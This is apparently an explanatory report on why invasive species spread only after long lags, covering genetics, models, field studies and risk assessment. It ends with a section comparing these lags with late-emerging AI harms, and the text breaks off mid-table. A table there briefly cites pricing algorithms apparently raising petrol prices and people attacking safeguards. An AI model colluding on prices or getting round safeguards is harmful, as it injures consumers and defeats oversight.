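The founders may bring genetic variants that are useless or slightly harmful at home but helpful elsewhere. Prentis, Wilson and colleagues, in *Adaptive evolution in invasive species*, give the example of *Eichhornia paniculata*, a water plant that spread naturally from Brazil to the Caribbean. Variants that promote self-fertilization are rare in Brazil, possibly because insects pollinate the plant reliably there. They have become more common in the Caribbean, where pollinators may be less reliable. Prentis and colleagues predict that most adaptation that takes tens of generations or fewer comes from such existing, or standing, variation.

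A small group of founders may lack useful gene variants found in the source population. If a useful variant makes up 5% of the copies of a gene in that population, ten founders with two copies each have a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% chance of not bringing it. For five separate groups of ten, the chance that none of them brings it is only 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%. Repeated introductions can therefore supply variants that a single introduction missed. Introductions from different regions can also combine variants that had never occurred together.

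Large losses of genetic diversity seem to be uncommon. In *Genomic investigations of successful invasions*, Kołodziejczyk, Fijarczyk and colleagues (2025) reviewed 120 studies and found that mixing between introduced populations had almost always made up for the smaller losses. Of the 101 studies of populations, only 19 reported a decrease in diversity, but only 51 compared the native and invaded ranges. If all 19 are among those 51, then 37% of the comparisons found a decrease, which is not so rare.

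Species can also adapt after losing genetic diversity. Prentis and colleagues describe three introduced populations of Canary Island St John's wort that were 45% less diverse than native ones by a standard genetic measure. The introduced populations still grew faster than their source populations, and they evolved different flowering times from one another in less than 50 years.

Genetic mixing does not always help an invader, because variants from long-separated populations can work badly together. Palmer amaranth, a farm weed, reached China from both North and South America. *Dynamic Genetic Changes Reveal* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that South American ancestry averaged 34% in recently established populations, 19% in invasive ones and 3% in those at the latest stage of spread. It concluded that selection had probably removed the South American variants. This is plausible, but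 the study compared populations in different places rather than following the same populations over time.

Useful variants can also come from another species. Prentis and colleagues report that the common sunflower acquired resistance to plant-eating animals by crossing with the beach sunflower. In two experiments in southern Texas, the resulting hybrid line had 55% higher fitness than common sunflowers without this ancestry. The botanists Norman Ellstrand and Kristina Schierenbeck proposed in 2000 that hybridisation, between species or between separate populations of one species, could explain some long lags. The lag would then be the time the partners take to meet and cross.

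Some species adapt in their native range before they are introduced elsewhere, so they don't need a lag phase in which to adapt. Common ragweed (*Ambrosia artemisiifolia*) is native to North America and invasive in Europe. *The utility of herbarium collections for genetic monitoring* describes a study that sequenced DNA from ragweed specimens up to 140 years old. As farmland expanded in North America, ragweed suited to disturbed ground probably spread there, and its descendants may have founded some of the most aggressive European populations.

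### How long a new mutation takes

If none of these sources supplies the variant, adaptation is delayed until a mutation produces it. Suppose a population stays at *N* = 1,000 adults, each with two copies of every gene. Each copy has a chance of *u* = 0.00001 per generation of mutating into a useful variant. One copy of the variant raises an individual's expected number of offspring by 5% (*s* = 0.05), and two copies raise it by about 10%.

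1. The population has 2*N* = 2,000 copies of the gene, so 2*Nu* = 0.02 useful mutations arise per generation, or one every 50 generations.
2. Most of them soon disappear, because the few individuals that carry a new variant may leave no offspring by chance. The probability that a new variant survives this stage is about 2*s*, or 10%.
3. Successful mutations therefore arise at a rate of 2*Nu* × 2*s* = 4*Nus* = 0.002 per generation. The average wait is 1/0.002 = 500 generations.
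4. A successful variant then takes about (2/*s*) ln(2*N*) = 40 × 7.6 ≈ 304 generations to spread through the whole population.

For an annual plant, that is about 800 years in total. The chance that a successful mutation arises within the first 50 generations is only 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%.

Population growth may pick up well before every individual has the variant. The table shows how long the variant takes to reach half of all gene copies from different starting shares, with the same 5% advantage. From an initial share *p*, this takes about (1/*s*) ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] generations.

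| Source of the variant | Initial share | Average wait for the variant | Further generations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mutation | 0.05% | 500 generations | 152 |
| Founders brought it | 5% | None | 59 |
| A second introduction or a hybrid cross | 25% | Until the partners meet | 22 |

Standing variation shortens the process because the population does not have to wait for a mutation, and the variant is already common enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate it. A cross can immediately make the variant even more common and also bring in useful variants of other genes. For an annual plant, 22 or 59 generations is consistent with the decades-long lags in herbarium records, but a tree that first flowers at 15 would need 330 years for even 22 generations.

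The calculation assumes random mating, a constant population and a constant advantage that depends on one gene. It also counts every adult as a potential parent. If only 100 of the 1,000 adults contribute to the next generation, the wait for a successful mutation can be up to ten times longer. The mutation rate matters just as much. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is reasonable if many different changes to a gene would help, but the rate for one specific change to a single DNA letter is typically closer to 1 in 100 million, which makes the average wait 500,000 generations. If changes to any of 50 genes would help, each at the rate of 1 in 100,000, the average wait falls from 500 generations to 10.

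Population size has a similar effect. With a million adults instead of 1,000, a successful mutation arises twice per generation on average. A small population is therefore less likely than a large one to obtain the mutation it needs. This suggests that new mutations more often speed up an invasion than start one.

Lee (2002) suggests that a lag may be the time a population needs to accumulate enough heritable variation, rather than enough individuals. The two are hard to separate because a growing population gains mutations faster, and new arrivals add both individuals and genetic variants.

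### Adapting to scarcity

A population below its Allee threshold has little time to adapt because it is shrinking. Kanarek and Webb, in *Allee effects, adaptive evolution, and invasion success*, asked whether it could still escape extinction. They used the equation for a strong Allee effect, but let the threshold itself evolve. In practice, the evolving trait might be a stronger scent for attracting mates or a tendency to stay close together. Without movement across space, their model is

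*du*/*dt* = *ru*(1 − *u*)(*u* − *a*²)

*da*/*dt* = −2*εra*(1 − *u*)

- *u* is the population's density as a share of the carrying capacity.
- *a*² is the Allee threshold, on the same scale.
- *r* sets the pace of reproduction.
- *ε* is the genetic variance, which measures how much individuals differ genetically in the trait.

In the second equation, the threshold falls whenever the population is below carrying capacity, and it falls faster with more genetic variance. The outcome depends on whether the threshold drops below the population size before the population dies out.

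In one run, the population started at 25% of carrying capacity with a threshold of 30%, *r* = 0.6 and *ε* = 0.02. Without evolution, it went extinct. With evolution, the equations give a decline to about 23%, by which point the threshold has fallen to the same level. The population then grows to carrying capacity. An observer would see a scarce population dwindle, hold steady and then grow rapidly, even though its environment had not changed.

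Rescue was more likely when the population started closer to the threshold, reproduced faster or had more genetic variance. When Kanarek and Webb added movement, the size of the initial patch also mattered. In the smallest patches, even a population at carrying capacity died out unless its genetic variance exceeded 0.02.

The model makes rescue too easy. It keeps the genetic variance constant, although a shrinking population tends to lose variation. It also leaves out chance and counts a population as extinct only when its density falls below 0.0001 of carrying capacity. If the carrying capacity is 1,000 animals, that threshold is a tenth of an animal, and a real population would often have died out before reaching it.

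There is also little direct evidence that species have evolved traits specifically to overcome Allee effects, as Kanarek and Webb acknowledge. Shaw and Kokko (2015) caution that such traits may not have evolved in a species that was rarely scarce in the past. The simulation therefore shows that adaptation could end this kind of lag, but not that it has done so in any real species.

### Purple loosestrife and horseweed

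Purple loosestrife (*Lythrum salicaria*), a wetland plant from Europe, provides some of the best field evidence of adaptation in an invader. It established itself around ports in New York and Maryland in the mid-18th century, but did not spread into central and northern Ontario, where the growing season is much shorter, until after the 1940s.

Colautti and Barrett (2013), in *Rapid Adaptation to Climate Facilitates Range Expansion of an Invasive Plant*, collected seeds from two northern, two intermediate and two southern populations. They grew plants from all six in three gardens along a 1,000-kilometre line from Virginia to Timmins in northern Ontario, with two seedlings from each of 17 families per population. From 2007 to 2010 they estimated how many fruits each plant produced. Because all six populations grew side by side in each garden, differences between them were mostly genetic.

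Northern purple loosestrife plants flower about three weeks earlier than southern ones. According to the University of Toronto's *Natural selection enables purple loosestrife to invade northern Ontario* (2013), this adaptation increased seed production in the northern climate more than 30-fold. Plants that flower late there face frost and a shortage of pollinators. In the south, early flowering is a disadvantage because the plants start to reproduce while they are still small. The summary of the study's data, *Rapid adaptation to climate facilitates range expansion of an invasive plant* (2014), reports a threefold disadvantage.

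Colautti and Barrett reject the alternative explanation that early-flowering plants came to Ontario directly from northern Europe, because North American plants form a single genetic cluster rather than several that each match a different part of Europe. Flowering time also changes gradually from south to north.

This is strong evidence that loosestrife adapted as it spread and that adaptation helped it thrive in the north. Colautti and Barrett infer that the northern populations diverged after the plant had moved north, so the change accompanied the expansion and may not have started it. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a lack of the right variants delayed the spread for two centuries.

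Horseweed (*Erigeron canadensis*) spread in the opposite direction, from North America to Europe. For *Rapid and repeated evolution of increased competitive ability in a global invader* (2026), Nagy, Callaway and colleagues grew horseweed from 100 native and 165 introduced populations in 5,048 glasshouse pots. They grew some plants alone, some with four other horseweeds from the same population and some with four plants of other species. Half the treatments included drought. They measured competitive ability by combining how fast horseweed grew with how well it tolerated neighbours.

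Introduced populations scored 19.2% higher. A few competitive lineages might have done most of the colonising, so Nagy and colleagues also compared native and introduced plants within the same genetic cluster. The introduced plants scored 37.1% higher in one cluster and 34.2% higher in another, but a third showed no significant difference. The advantage appeared only in competition with other species. All four of those species are native to Eurasia, where many of the introduced populations came from, so some of the advantage may reflect adaptation to familiar competitors.

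The study shows that competitive ability probably evolved at least twice, but it doesn't show when. Horseweed arrived in Europe in the 17th century and was common in Central Europe by the mid-18th. Plants collected recently could have inherited changes that evolved long after the species had spread.

### Cases that began with a lag

Nota, Bertolino and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation to bioinvasions*, say that lags reflect the time needed for adaptation. They cite earlier reviews for this rather than a study that followed a population as it adapted. They also point out that adaptation can happen at any stage, including before departure and during transport or cultivation, so a late expansion is poor evidence of late adaptation.

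Velvetleaf, an Asian plant, comes closer to a test. Lee reports that it probably reached the United States before 1700 but became an aggressive weed of Midwestern fields only in the past century or so. Populations that compete with soybeans have evolved to change their growth in response to shade, which lets them grow taller than the crop, but populations in maize, which velvetleaf cannot outgrow, have not. However, soybean farming expanded across the Midwest in the same period, so the new fields may have ended the lag before the plant adapted.

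The clearest case of genetic change producing an invader is common cordgrass, the grass that later spread on Sylt. Smooth cordgrass, the American species in Willapa Bay, also reached southern England in the early 19th century and crossed with a native relative there. Botanists collected the hybrid in 1870. It was sterile because the parents' chromosomes did not pair properly. By the early 1890s, the hybrid's chromosomes had doubled, which gave each one a matching partner and produced a fertile plant, common cordgrass.

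Doubling may also have preserved the vigour common in first-generation hybrids. This vigour usually fades as later generations reshuffle the parents' genes. In a plant like common cordgrass, each chromosome pairs with its own copy, so both parents' genes stay together. Prentis and colleagues think this probably explains why such hybrids are often successful invaders.

Decades therefore passed between the American parent's arrival and the invader's appearance, much as Ellstrand and Schierenbeck proposed. But the invader was a new species, and nobody could have found it by counting either parent. Lee also reports that common cordgrass has little heritable variation, so its later spread on Sylt is less likely to be due to further adaptation and somewhat more likely to be due to warming.

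Holt, Barfield and Gomulkiewicz point out in *Theories of Niche Conservatism and Evolution* that if adaptation often ends lags, lags should last longer where the new environment differs more from the old one. Herbarium records could help test this, because many species have a lag in one region but not in another. Longer lags in less suitable places would still be weak evidence for adaptation, since a poorly suited plant population grows more slowly even if it never adapts.

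A better test would be to store seeds during the quiet period and later grow them beside seeds from the expansion. If the newer plants did better under the original conditions, researchers would know that the population had changed. Regular samples could show whether it changed before its growth sped up. Biologists have dated adaptation in a similar way in the fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura*, which reached North America from Europe. Lee reports that its wing length did not vary with latitude one decade after its introduction, but did within two decades. To link such a change to the end of a lag, researchers would also need population counts from the same years.

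## Can the end of a lag be predicted?

For most species, nobody can yet predict when a lag will end or tell whether a scarce population is in one. Ecologists are somewhat better at estimating how many species in a large group will escape into the wild, and at identifying those most likely to cause harm.

### Reading a cause from a growth curve

*Invasion lags* (Coutts, Helmstedt and Bennett, 2018) tested how much an observer can learn from the course of an invasion. The researchers simulated a population spreading across a fragmented landscape and ended its lag with a sudden change in dispersal. They therefore knew what had ended the lag, which field ecologists rarely do, but they still found almost no ability to predict lags. One likely reason is that a population that will grow rapidly next year can have the same flat record as one that will stay scarce.

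They also found that an observer who relies on the shape of the curve and on coincidences in timing runs a real risk of blaming the wrong cause. For example, suppose that events that could plausibly end a plant's lag, such as a fire, a wet year or the loss of a grazing animal, happen at random on an island about once every five years. An ecologist who looks back over the three years before an outbreak has a 45% chance (1 − e^(−0.6)) of finding at least one such event, even if none of them affected the plant.

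Coutts and colleagues suggest that constructing such explanations after the event can lead ecologists to believe that they can predict lags. This criticism applies to many of the triggers described earlier, including the heavy rain before the outbreak of St John's wort in Australia. It applies less to the Florida figs, a better-supported case.

### Traits and records from other countries

A manager who cannot learn much from the growth curve might look at the species' traits instead. Larkin hoped that these would predict the length of a lag. If a long-lived tree that depends on animals usually had a longer lag than an annual grass, managers could give the tree a longer "probationary period" before declaring it safe.

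Larkin's results from the Midwest gave little basis for setting such periods. Woody plants had shorter lags than herbaceous ones, although he had expected the opposite because herbaceous plants have shorter generations. Accidental contaminants of seed and other goods spread soonest, although he had expected deliberately introduced plants to do so. Lags varied widely among plants with the same traits, and the traits explained only a modest part of the variation. Larkin also measured lags from running totals of specimens, so some of the lags may not be real.

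Robeck and colleagues used yearly counts for 1,731 species to test whether traits predicted lags. None of the traits predicted how long a lag lasted, but the chance of having one depended on a combination of life span and breeding system. Annuals were less likely than perennials to have a lag among self-fertilising plants, but more likely among plants that need pollen from another individual.

They also report that perennials were overrepresented, at 63%, among the 88 species with lags of more than 100 years. But perennials made up about 60% of all species in the trait analysis. The significance test seems to have compared the 63% with an even split between annuals and perennials, which makes a small difference look important.

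Close relatives were not much more informative. Robeck and colleagues used a statistic called Blomberg's *K* to measure how similar related plants were in lag length. *K* is near 0 if relatedness makes little difference, and 1 if relatives are as similar as a simple model of random evolutionary change predicts. It was 0.2 or less in every region.

The same species in another country is a poor guide too. As described earlier, most plants that had established themselves in several regions had a lag in some of them but not in others. The proportions are close to what chance alone would produce. If every plant had a 35% chance of a lag in each region, whatever it did elsewhere, the results would be:

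| | Lag in every region | Lag in some regions | No lag anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in two regions | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| Plants in three regions | 4% | 68% | 27% |
| Observed | 12% | 58% | 30% |

Judging by the numbers of series and species, these plants had established themselves in about 2.7 of the regions on average. Robeck and colleagues suggest that species which never lag may be easier to identify, because more species consistently lacked a lag than consistently had one. A simpler explanation is that lags are the less common outcome in the table, so by chance alone more species would lack a lag in every region than have one in every region.

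A plant that spread immediately in Australia may therefore stay scarce in Britain for decades before it spreads there. A record of damage elsewhere is still a useful warning, as it would have been for the spiny water flea in Lake Mendota, but a clean record is less useful as reassurance. *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (Peyton, Rorke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of invasive species worldwide had no previous history of invasion.

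### Hazard rates and invasion debt

It may be possible to estimate how many plants will escape even if nobody can predict which ones. Statisticians describe such events with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If 1,000 garden plants each have a hazard rate of 2% a year, about 20 should escape next year.

Duncan (2021), in *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations*, applied hazard rates to the time between a plant's introduction and its naturalisation, the point at which it establishes itself in the wild. These lags, like those from the nursery catalogues, are not directly comparable with the herbarium lags. If *h*(*t*) is the hazard rate *t* years after introduction, the share of plants that have not yet naturalised is

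*S*(*t*) = exp[−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) *du*]

and plants naturalise at the rate *h*(*t*) × *S*(*t*), as a share of all those introduced.

Duncan predicted that the distribution of lag times would have a single peak. In an invented example, a new garden plant grows in only a few gardens at first, so it has few chances to escape. As more people plant it, the hazard (its chance of escaping in a given year if it hasn't already) rises. If the hazard after *t* years is 0.0004*t*, it reaches 2% a year after 50 years. Few such plants escape early, because the hazard is still low, and few escape very late, because most have already escaped. The most common lag is 50 years, the mean is 63 and the standard deviation is 33.

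He also predicted that the mean and variance of lag times would fall as horticulture grew. In the example, if the hazard rises four times as fast, the most common lag falls to 25 years, the mean to 31 and the standard deviation to 16. Downey and Duncan (2024) give some support for this mechanism. They found that woody garden plants were more likely to naturalise if people had planted more of them and if they had been in the region longer. Small seeds and dispersal by wind or animals also made naturalisation more likely.

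Dates of introduction and naturalisation for plants in Britain supported both of Duncan's predictions. But *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times*, which used the New Zealand nursery catalogues described earlier, found no significant change in lag times over more than 130 years, so the decline may not be general.

Lags can also appear shorter for later arrivals because their records cover fewer years. In 2020, a plant introduced in 1980 could not yet have a recorded lag of more than 40 years. In Larkin's data, plants that arrived earlier seemed to have longer lags, but the pattern disappeared when he used 50 years of records for each species. An analyst can reduce this problem by including plants that have not yet escaped, since each year without an escape is evidence about the yearly chance of escape.

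Hazard rates also help to explain how an invasion debt grows and shrinks. If a country imports ten species a year, all of which naturalise eventually, and the average lag is 60 years, then at any time the debt is about 10 × 60 = 600 species that have not yet naturalised. Doubling imports eventually doubles the debt to 1,200. If more planting then halves the average lag, the debt falls back to 600.

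Duncan makes the general point that trade increases the debt by bringing in more species but can also reduce it by shortening lags. Shorter lags reduce the debt only because species escape sooner, so a small debt is not evidence of a safe import policy.

### What a clean record proves

The same arithmetic can show how much a quiet period should reassure a manager. Suppose that half of all introduced species are harmless and the other half are dangerous, with a constant hazard rate of 5% a year. A dangerous species stays quiet for *t* years with probability e^(−0.05*t*), while a harmless one always stays quiet. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a species is dangerous after *t* quiet years is

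P(dangerous) = 0.5e^(−0.05*t*) / (0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.05*t*))

After 20 quiet years, e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, so the probability that the species is dangerous is 0.37 / 1.37, or about 27%. Twenty quiet years are evidence of safety, but more than a quarter of species with that record are still dangerous.

The result depends on what sort of danger the manager has in mind:

| Quiet years | Hazard of 5% a year | Hazard of 1% a year | Danger needs a condition that has not occurred |
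|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 38% | 48% | 50% |
| 20 | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| 40 | 12% | 40% | 50% |
| 60 | 5% | 35% | 50% |

The last column describes a plant like the Florida fig before its wasp arrived. Neither a harmless fig nor a dangerous one would have spread in those years, so no one could have used the lack of spread to tell them apart. If the condition had been present in five of the 20 years, only those five would count, and the probability would fall to 44%.

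It can be hard to know which years count as evidence of safety. An observer who knew only that the spiny water flea needs cool water might have counted the four cool summers before the outbreak in Lake Mendota, but none of them followed an early spring like the one in 2009.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed if the species had spread, and that the manager knows the starting share of dangerous species. A starting share of half is far too high for most groups. Peyton and colleagues cite estimates that about 6% of introduced plants and 22% of introduced invertebrates become invasive. With a hazard of 5% a year, 20 quiet years would reduce these figures to 2.3% and 9%, respectively.

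There is some evidence that quiet years are informative in practice. New Zealand's invasive ornamental plants had naturalised sooner than its other ornamentals, and neither life form nor how often nurseries listed a plant explained the difference. A long delay before naturalising is therefore a mildly good sign for a garden plant there, though it does not rule out a later invasion.

### The case for precaution and its cost

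Crooks concluded from long lags that people should assume any invader can have undesirable effects, and that long periods of apparently consistent behaviour can be poor predictors of what it will do. Coutts and colleagues also call a precautionary approach the only sound practice for most alien species.

Most introduced species never become harmful. Peyton and colleagues report that 2,016 non-native species have established themselves in Great Britain and that 194 of them, about 10%, are invasive and harm biodiversity. A programme to remove all 2,016 would spend most of its effort on species that have done no known damage, and some of the work would disturb native wildlife.

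If 6% of introduced plants become harmful and early removal always works, removing a plant roughly breaks even on average when the eventual damage would be 1/0.06 ≈ 17 times the cost of removal. If harmful plants start causing damage at a hazard of 5% a year, 20 quiet years make a plant less likely to be harmful, and the break-even point rises to about 44 times the cost. It stays at 17 if the danger depends on a condition that has not occurred, because the quiet years are then no evidence of safety.

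Damage can easily exceed such multiples, because a few species cause most of it. Peyton and colleagues cite an estimate that invasive species cost the British economy about £3.9 billion a year, largely because of one disease, ash dieback. This favours precaution wherever it is cheap, and it is usually cheapest before a species arrives. Larkin found that people had deliberately introduced 85% of the species in his study with known origins, mainly as ornamentals. If a nursery refuses to import such a plant, it loses some sales and gardeners have less choice, but nobody has to search the countryside for the plant later.

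Crooks's principle does not help a manager decide which of the species already present to address first. Even if every species might be dangerous, a limited budget covers only a few of them.

### Weed risk assessments

Assessors can often tell which plants are more likely to be invasive, even though it may be impossible to predict when a plant will spread. *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk* is therefore too pessimistic when it describes harmless species and future invaders as indistinguishable because lags are not currently predictable.

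The best-known method is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment. Assessors score a plant by answering questions about its climate preferences, its biology, how it reproduces and disperses, and whether it has been a weed elsewhere. Plants that score 0 or less may enter, those that score 6 or more may not, and those in between need further evaluation.

*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared tests of the system in places including Hawaii, Florida and the Czech Republic. On average, the system correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of non-invaders. Some of the other 30% of non-invaders were sent for further evaluation rather than refused. *Invasive Exotics Prevention* (Gordon, 2008) reports that a second round of screening reduced the share of undecided plants from 27% to 10%.

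These rates look less impressive when invaders are rare. If 60 of 1,000 plants would become invasive, and the system works as well on all 60 as it does on major invaders, it would reject 54 of them but also reject or hold back 282 of the 940 harmless plants. Only about one in six of the plants it stopped would be an invader. Acceptance is more informative, because at most six of the roughly 660 accepted plants would be invaders, which lowers the risk from 6% to less than 1%.

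Lags make these accuracy figures uncertain. The tests compare scores with what each plant has done so far, so a plant that is still in a lag counts as a non-invader. The test then records a false alarm if the system rejected the plant and a success if the system accepted it, even though the plant may spread 30 years later. In *Weed risk assessment*, Hulme (2012) raised broader objections, including the lack of measures of uncertainty, the difficulty of measuring impact and the influence of assessors' own priorities. He also noted that people rarely evaluate how well such assessments work.

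Assessment is still useful for deciding what to look for. Brazilian peppertree came to Florida in 1898 as a garden plant. Birds were probably spreading its seeds widely by the early 1900s, but the species took almost 60 years to become invasive. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, recommends risk assessments to find plants like this during the lag.

### Watch lists and sleeper lists

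Lists of specific threats are easier to check than scores, if someone returns to them. In 2013, experts reviewed 591 invasive species not yet established in Great Britain and chose 92 that seemed likely to arrive within ten years, establish themselves and do harm. Peyton and colleagues checked the list a decade later, in what they describe as the first systematic test of this method.

By the end of 2022, 31 of the 92 species had arrived, including nine of the top ten. Another 112 non-native species that were not on the list had also arrived. Most were probably harmless, but 24 may have negative effects. If those 24 count as misses, the experts had named 31 of 55 potentially harmful arrivals, or 56%. A further 22 have uncertain effects, and if all are harmful too, the share drops to 40%.

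This is a good result for a short list, but it does not show that experts can predict the end of a lag. Nineteen of the 31 species had reached Britain before, so the experts were often predicting that a species would arrive again, whereas the end of a lag usually has no precedent in the same place. People may also have looked harder for the listed species. Only nine of the arrivals had established lasting populations by the end of the decade.

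Australia has listed plants that were already in the country. According to Weeds Australia's *Weed species targeted for national eradication*, a government bureau named 17 agricultural "sleeper weeds" as priorities for eradication in 2006. A 2001 list contained 28 environmental weeds that posed a serious threat, had a limited distribution and seemed possible to eradicate or contain. Four plants are on both lists. Governments no longer formally use the 2001 list, but work continues against some of its species.

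Weeds Australia gives no figures on how many of these plants later spread, and such figures would be hard to interpret because nobody can find out whether an eradicated plant was a sleeper. To test the choices, researchers would need to compare untreated listed plants with similar unlisted ones.

O'Uhuru, Morelli and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying new invasive plants in the face of climate change*, looked for plants that a specific trigger, climate change, might make invasive. From 1,795 introduced plants established in the northeastern United States, they examined 169 that other states regulated, or that had a record of invasion elsewhere and were under consideration for regulation. For each plant, they compared winter temperatures and rainfall in the places where it was abundant with the present and expected climate of the Northeast. The climate was likely to become more suitable for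 81 plants. Of these, they gave priority to 18 that also had serious ecological effects and grew in fewer than 20 counties.

The method leaves out most of the 1,795 plants because they have no comparable record of trouble, and it cannot identify a plant whose lag will end when a pollinator arrives or a grazing animal is removed. But it gives managers a short list and a condition to watch, without requiring them to predict the year a lag will end. Later surveys can also test the prediction that, as the Northeast warms, untreated plants on the list will spread more than equally scarce plants for which the climate has not improved.

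## Do AI harms surface late for comparable reasons?

Some do, but the measured delays are much shorter than those in ecology. AI systems have had new effects when the people around them changed, when someone added tools, and when more people or firms used them. Each change roughly matches a cause of lag phases in introduced species. None of the studies below makes this comparison, so the matches in this table are inferences.

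| What ends the quiet period in an invasion | Nearest equivalent in AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment changes | The people or conditions around a system change | Hospital alerts during COVID-19 |
| A missing partner species arrives | Someone adds tools or computing power to a finished model | Higher test scores after release |
| The population passes a threshold | Enough competitors use similar systems | Petrol prices in Germany |
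| Nothing, because growth was exponential all along | Use grows while the risk per use stays the same | Rare harms in chatbot conversations |
| The species adapts | An algorithm learns, or people learn how to misuse it | Petrol prices again; attacks on safeguards |

### Hospital alerts when the patients changed

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score for each patient and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one per patient per day. The study aligned the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

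| Weeks from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| +1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| +2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| +3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| +5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the share stayed between 9% and 10%, so nobody could have predicted the increase from the alerts alone. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

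Part of the increase arose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept healthier patients away. If none of these missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The drop in patients therefore explains at most about 5 of the 11 percentage points by which the share rose in those six weeks, and additional alerts explain the rest.

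Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were correct. Many of the remaining patients were very ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. But even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Many hospitals also respond to sepsis alerts with procedures meant for bacterial infections, which may not suit patients with COVID-19. The study is good evidence that a change in the patients can quickly alter what a system does, but it does not show that the change harmed patients.

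### Doctors' skills after AI arrived

An AI system can also change its surroundings, including the skills of the people who work with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

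*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in November and December 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the tool then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from roughly three months before the tool arrived and three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

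Before the tool arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors come to rely on the tool and pay less attention without it.

However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. In the later period, even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Either the doctors had also become less attentive when using the tool, or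 these patients had fewer adenomas to find.

The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), so if the doctors missed more growths, the additional ones were probably less dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across.

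| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for the mix of patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse in the last phase than in the first. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the last phase, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the adjusted 31% fall in Poland is therefore unlikely in the Norwegian group.

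Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the tool. Pedersen and colleagues also excluded growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which may have been the ones the Polish doctors missed.

If the Polish doctors' loss of skill is real, it took only about three months to appear. Budzyń and colleagues could measure it because the tool was off on some days. In a clinic where the tool is always on, the loss might go unnoticed until the tool failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without one. The loss would then be a latent risk, triggered by the failure or the move.

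### New tools for a finished model

Florida's fig trees could not spread until their wasp arrived, and a language model may similarly be unable to do a task until someone connects it to the right tool. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed early examples. These included teaching a model to use a calculator or web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, and having it assign parts of a task to copies of itself. To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much extra training would have had the same effect:

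compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

- *C* is the computation that went into training the model.
- *C*′ is the computation it would take to train a model that scores as well without the enhancement.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

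Most of the enhancements had gains above 5 on at least one test. A gain on one test does not mean the model is better at everything. The individual figures are also rough, because Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other people's papers.

More recent work has found similar effects. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When a model carried out tasks as an agent, the testers' setup affected the results much more than the model version did.

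In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers let each model use far more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than testers normally allow, and let it submit answers repeatedly.

| Test | Usual limit, tokens | New limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
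|---|---|---|---|
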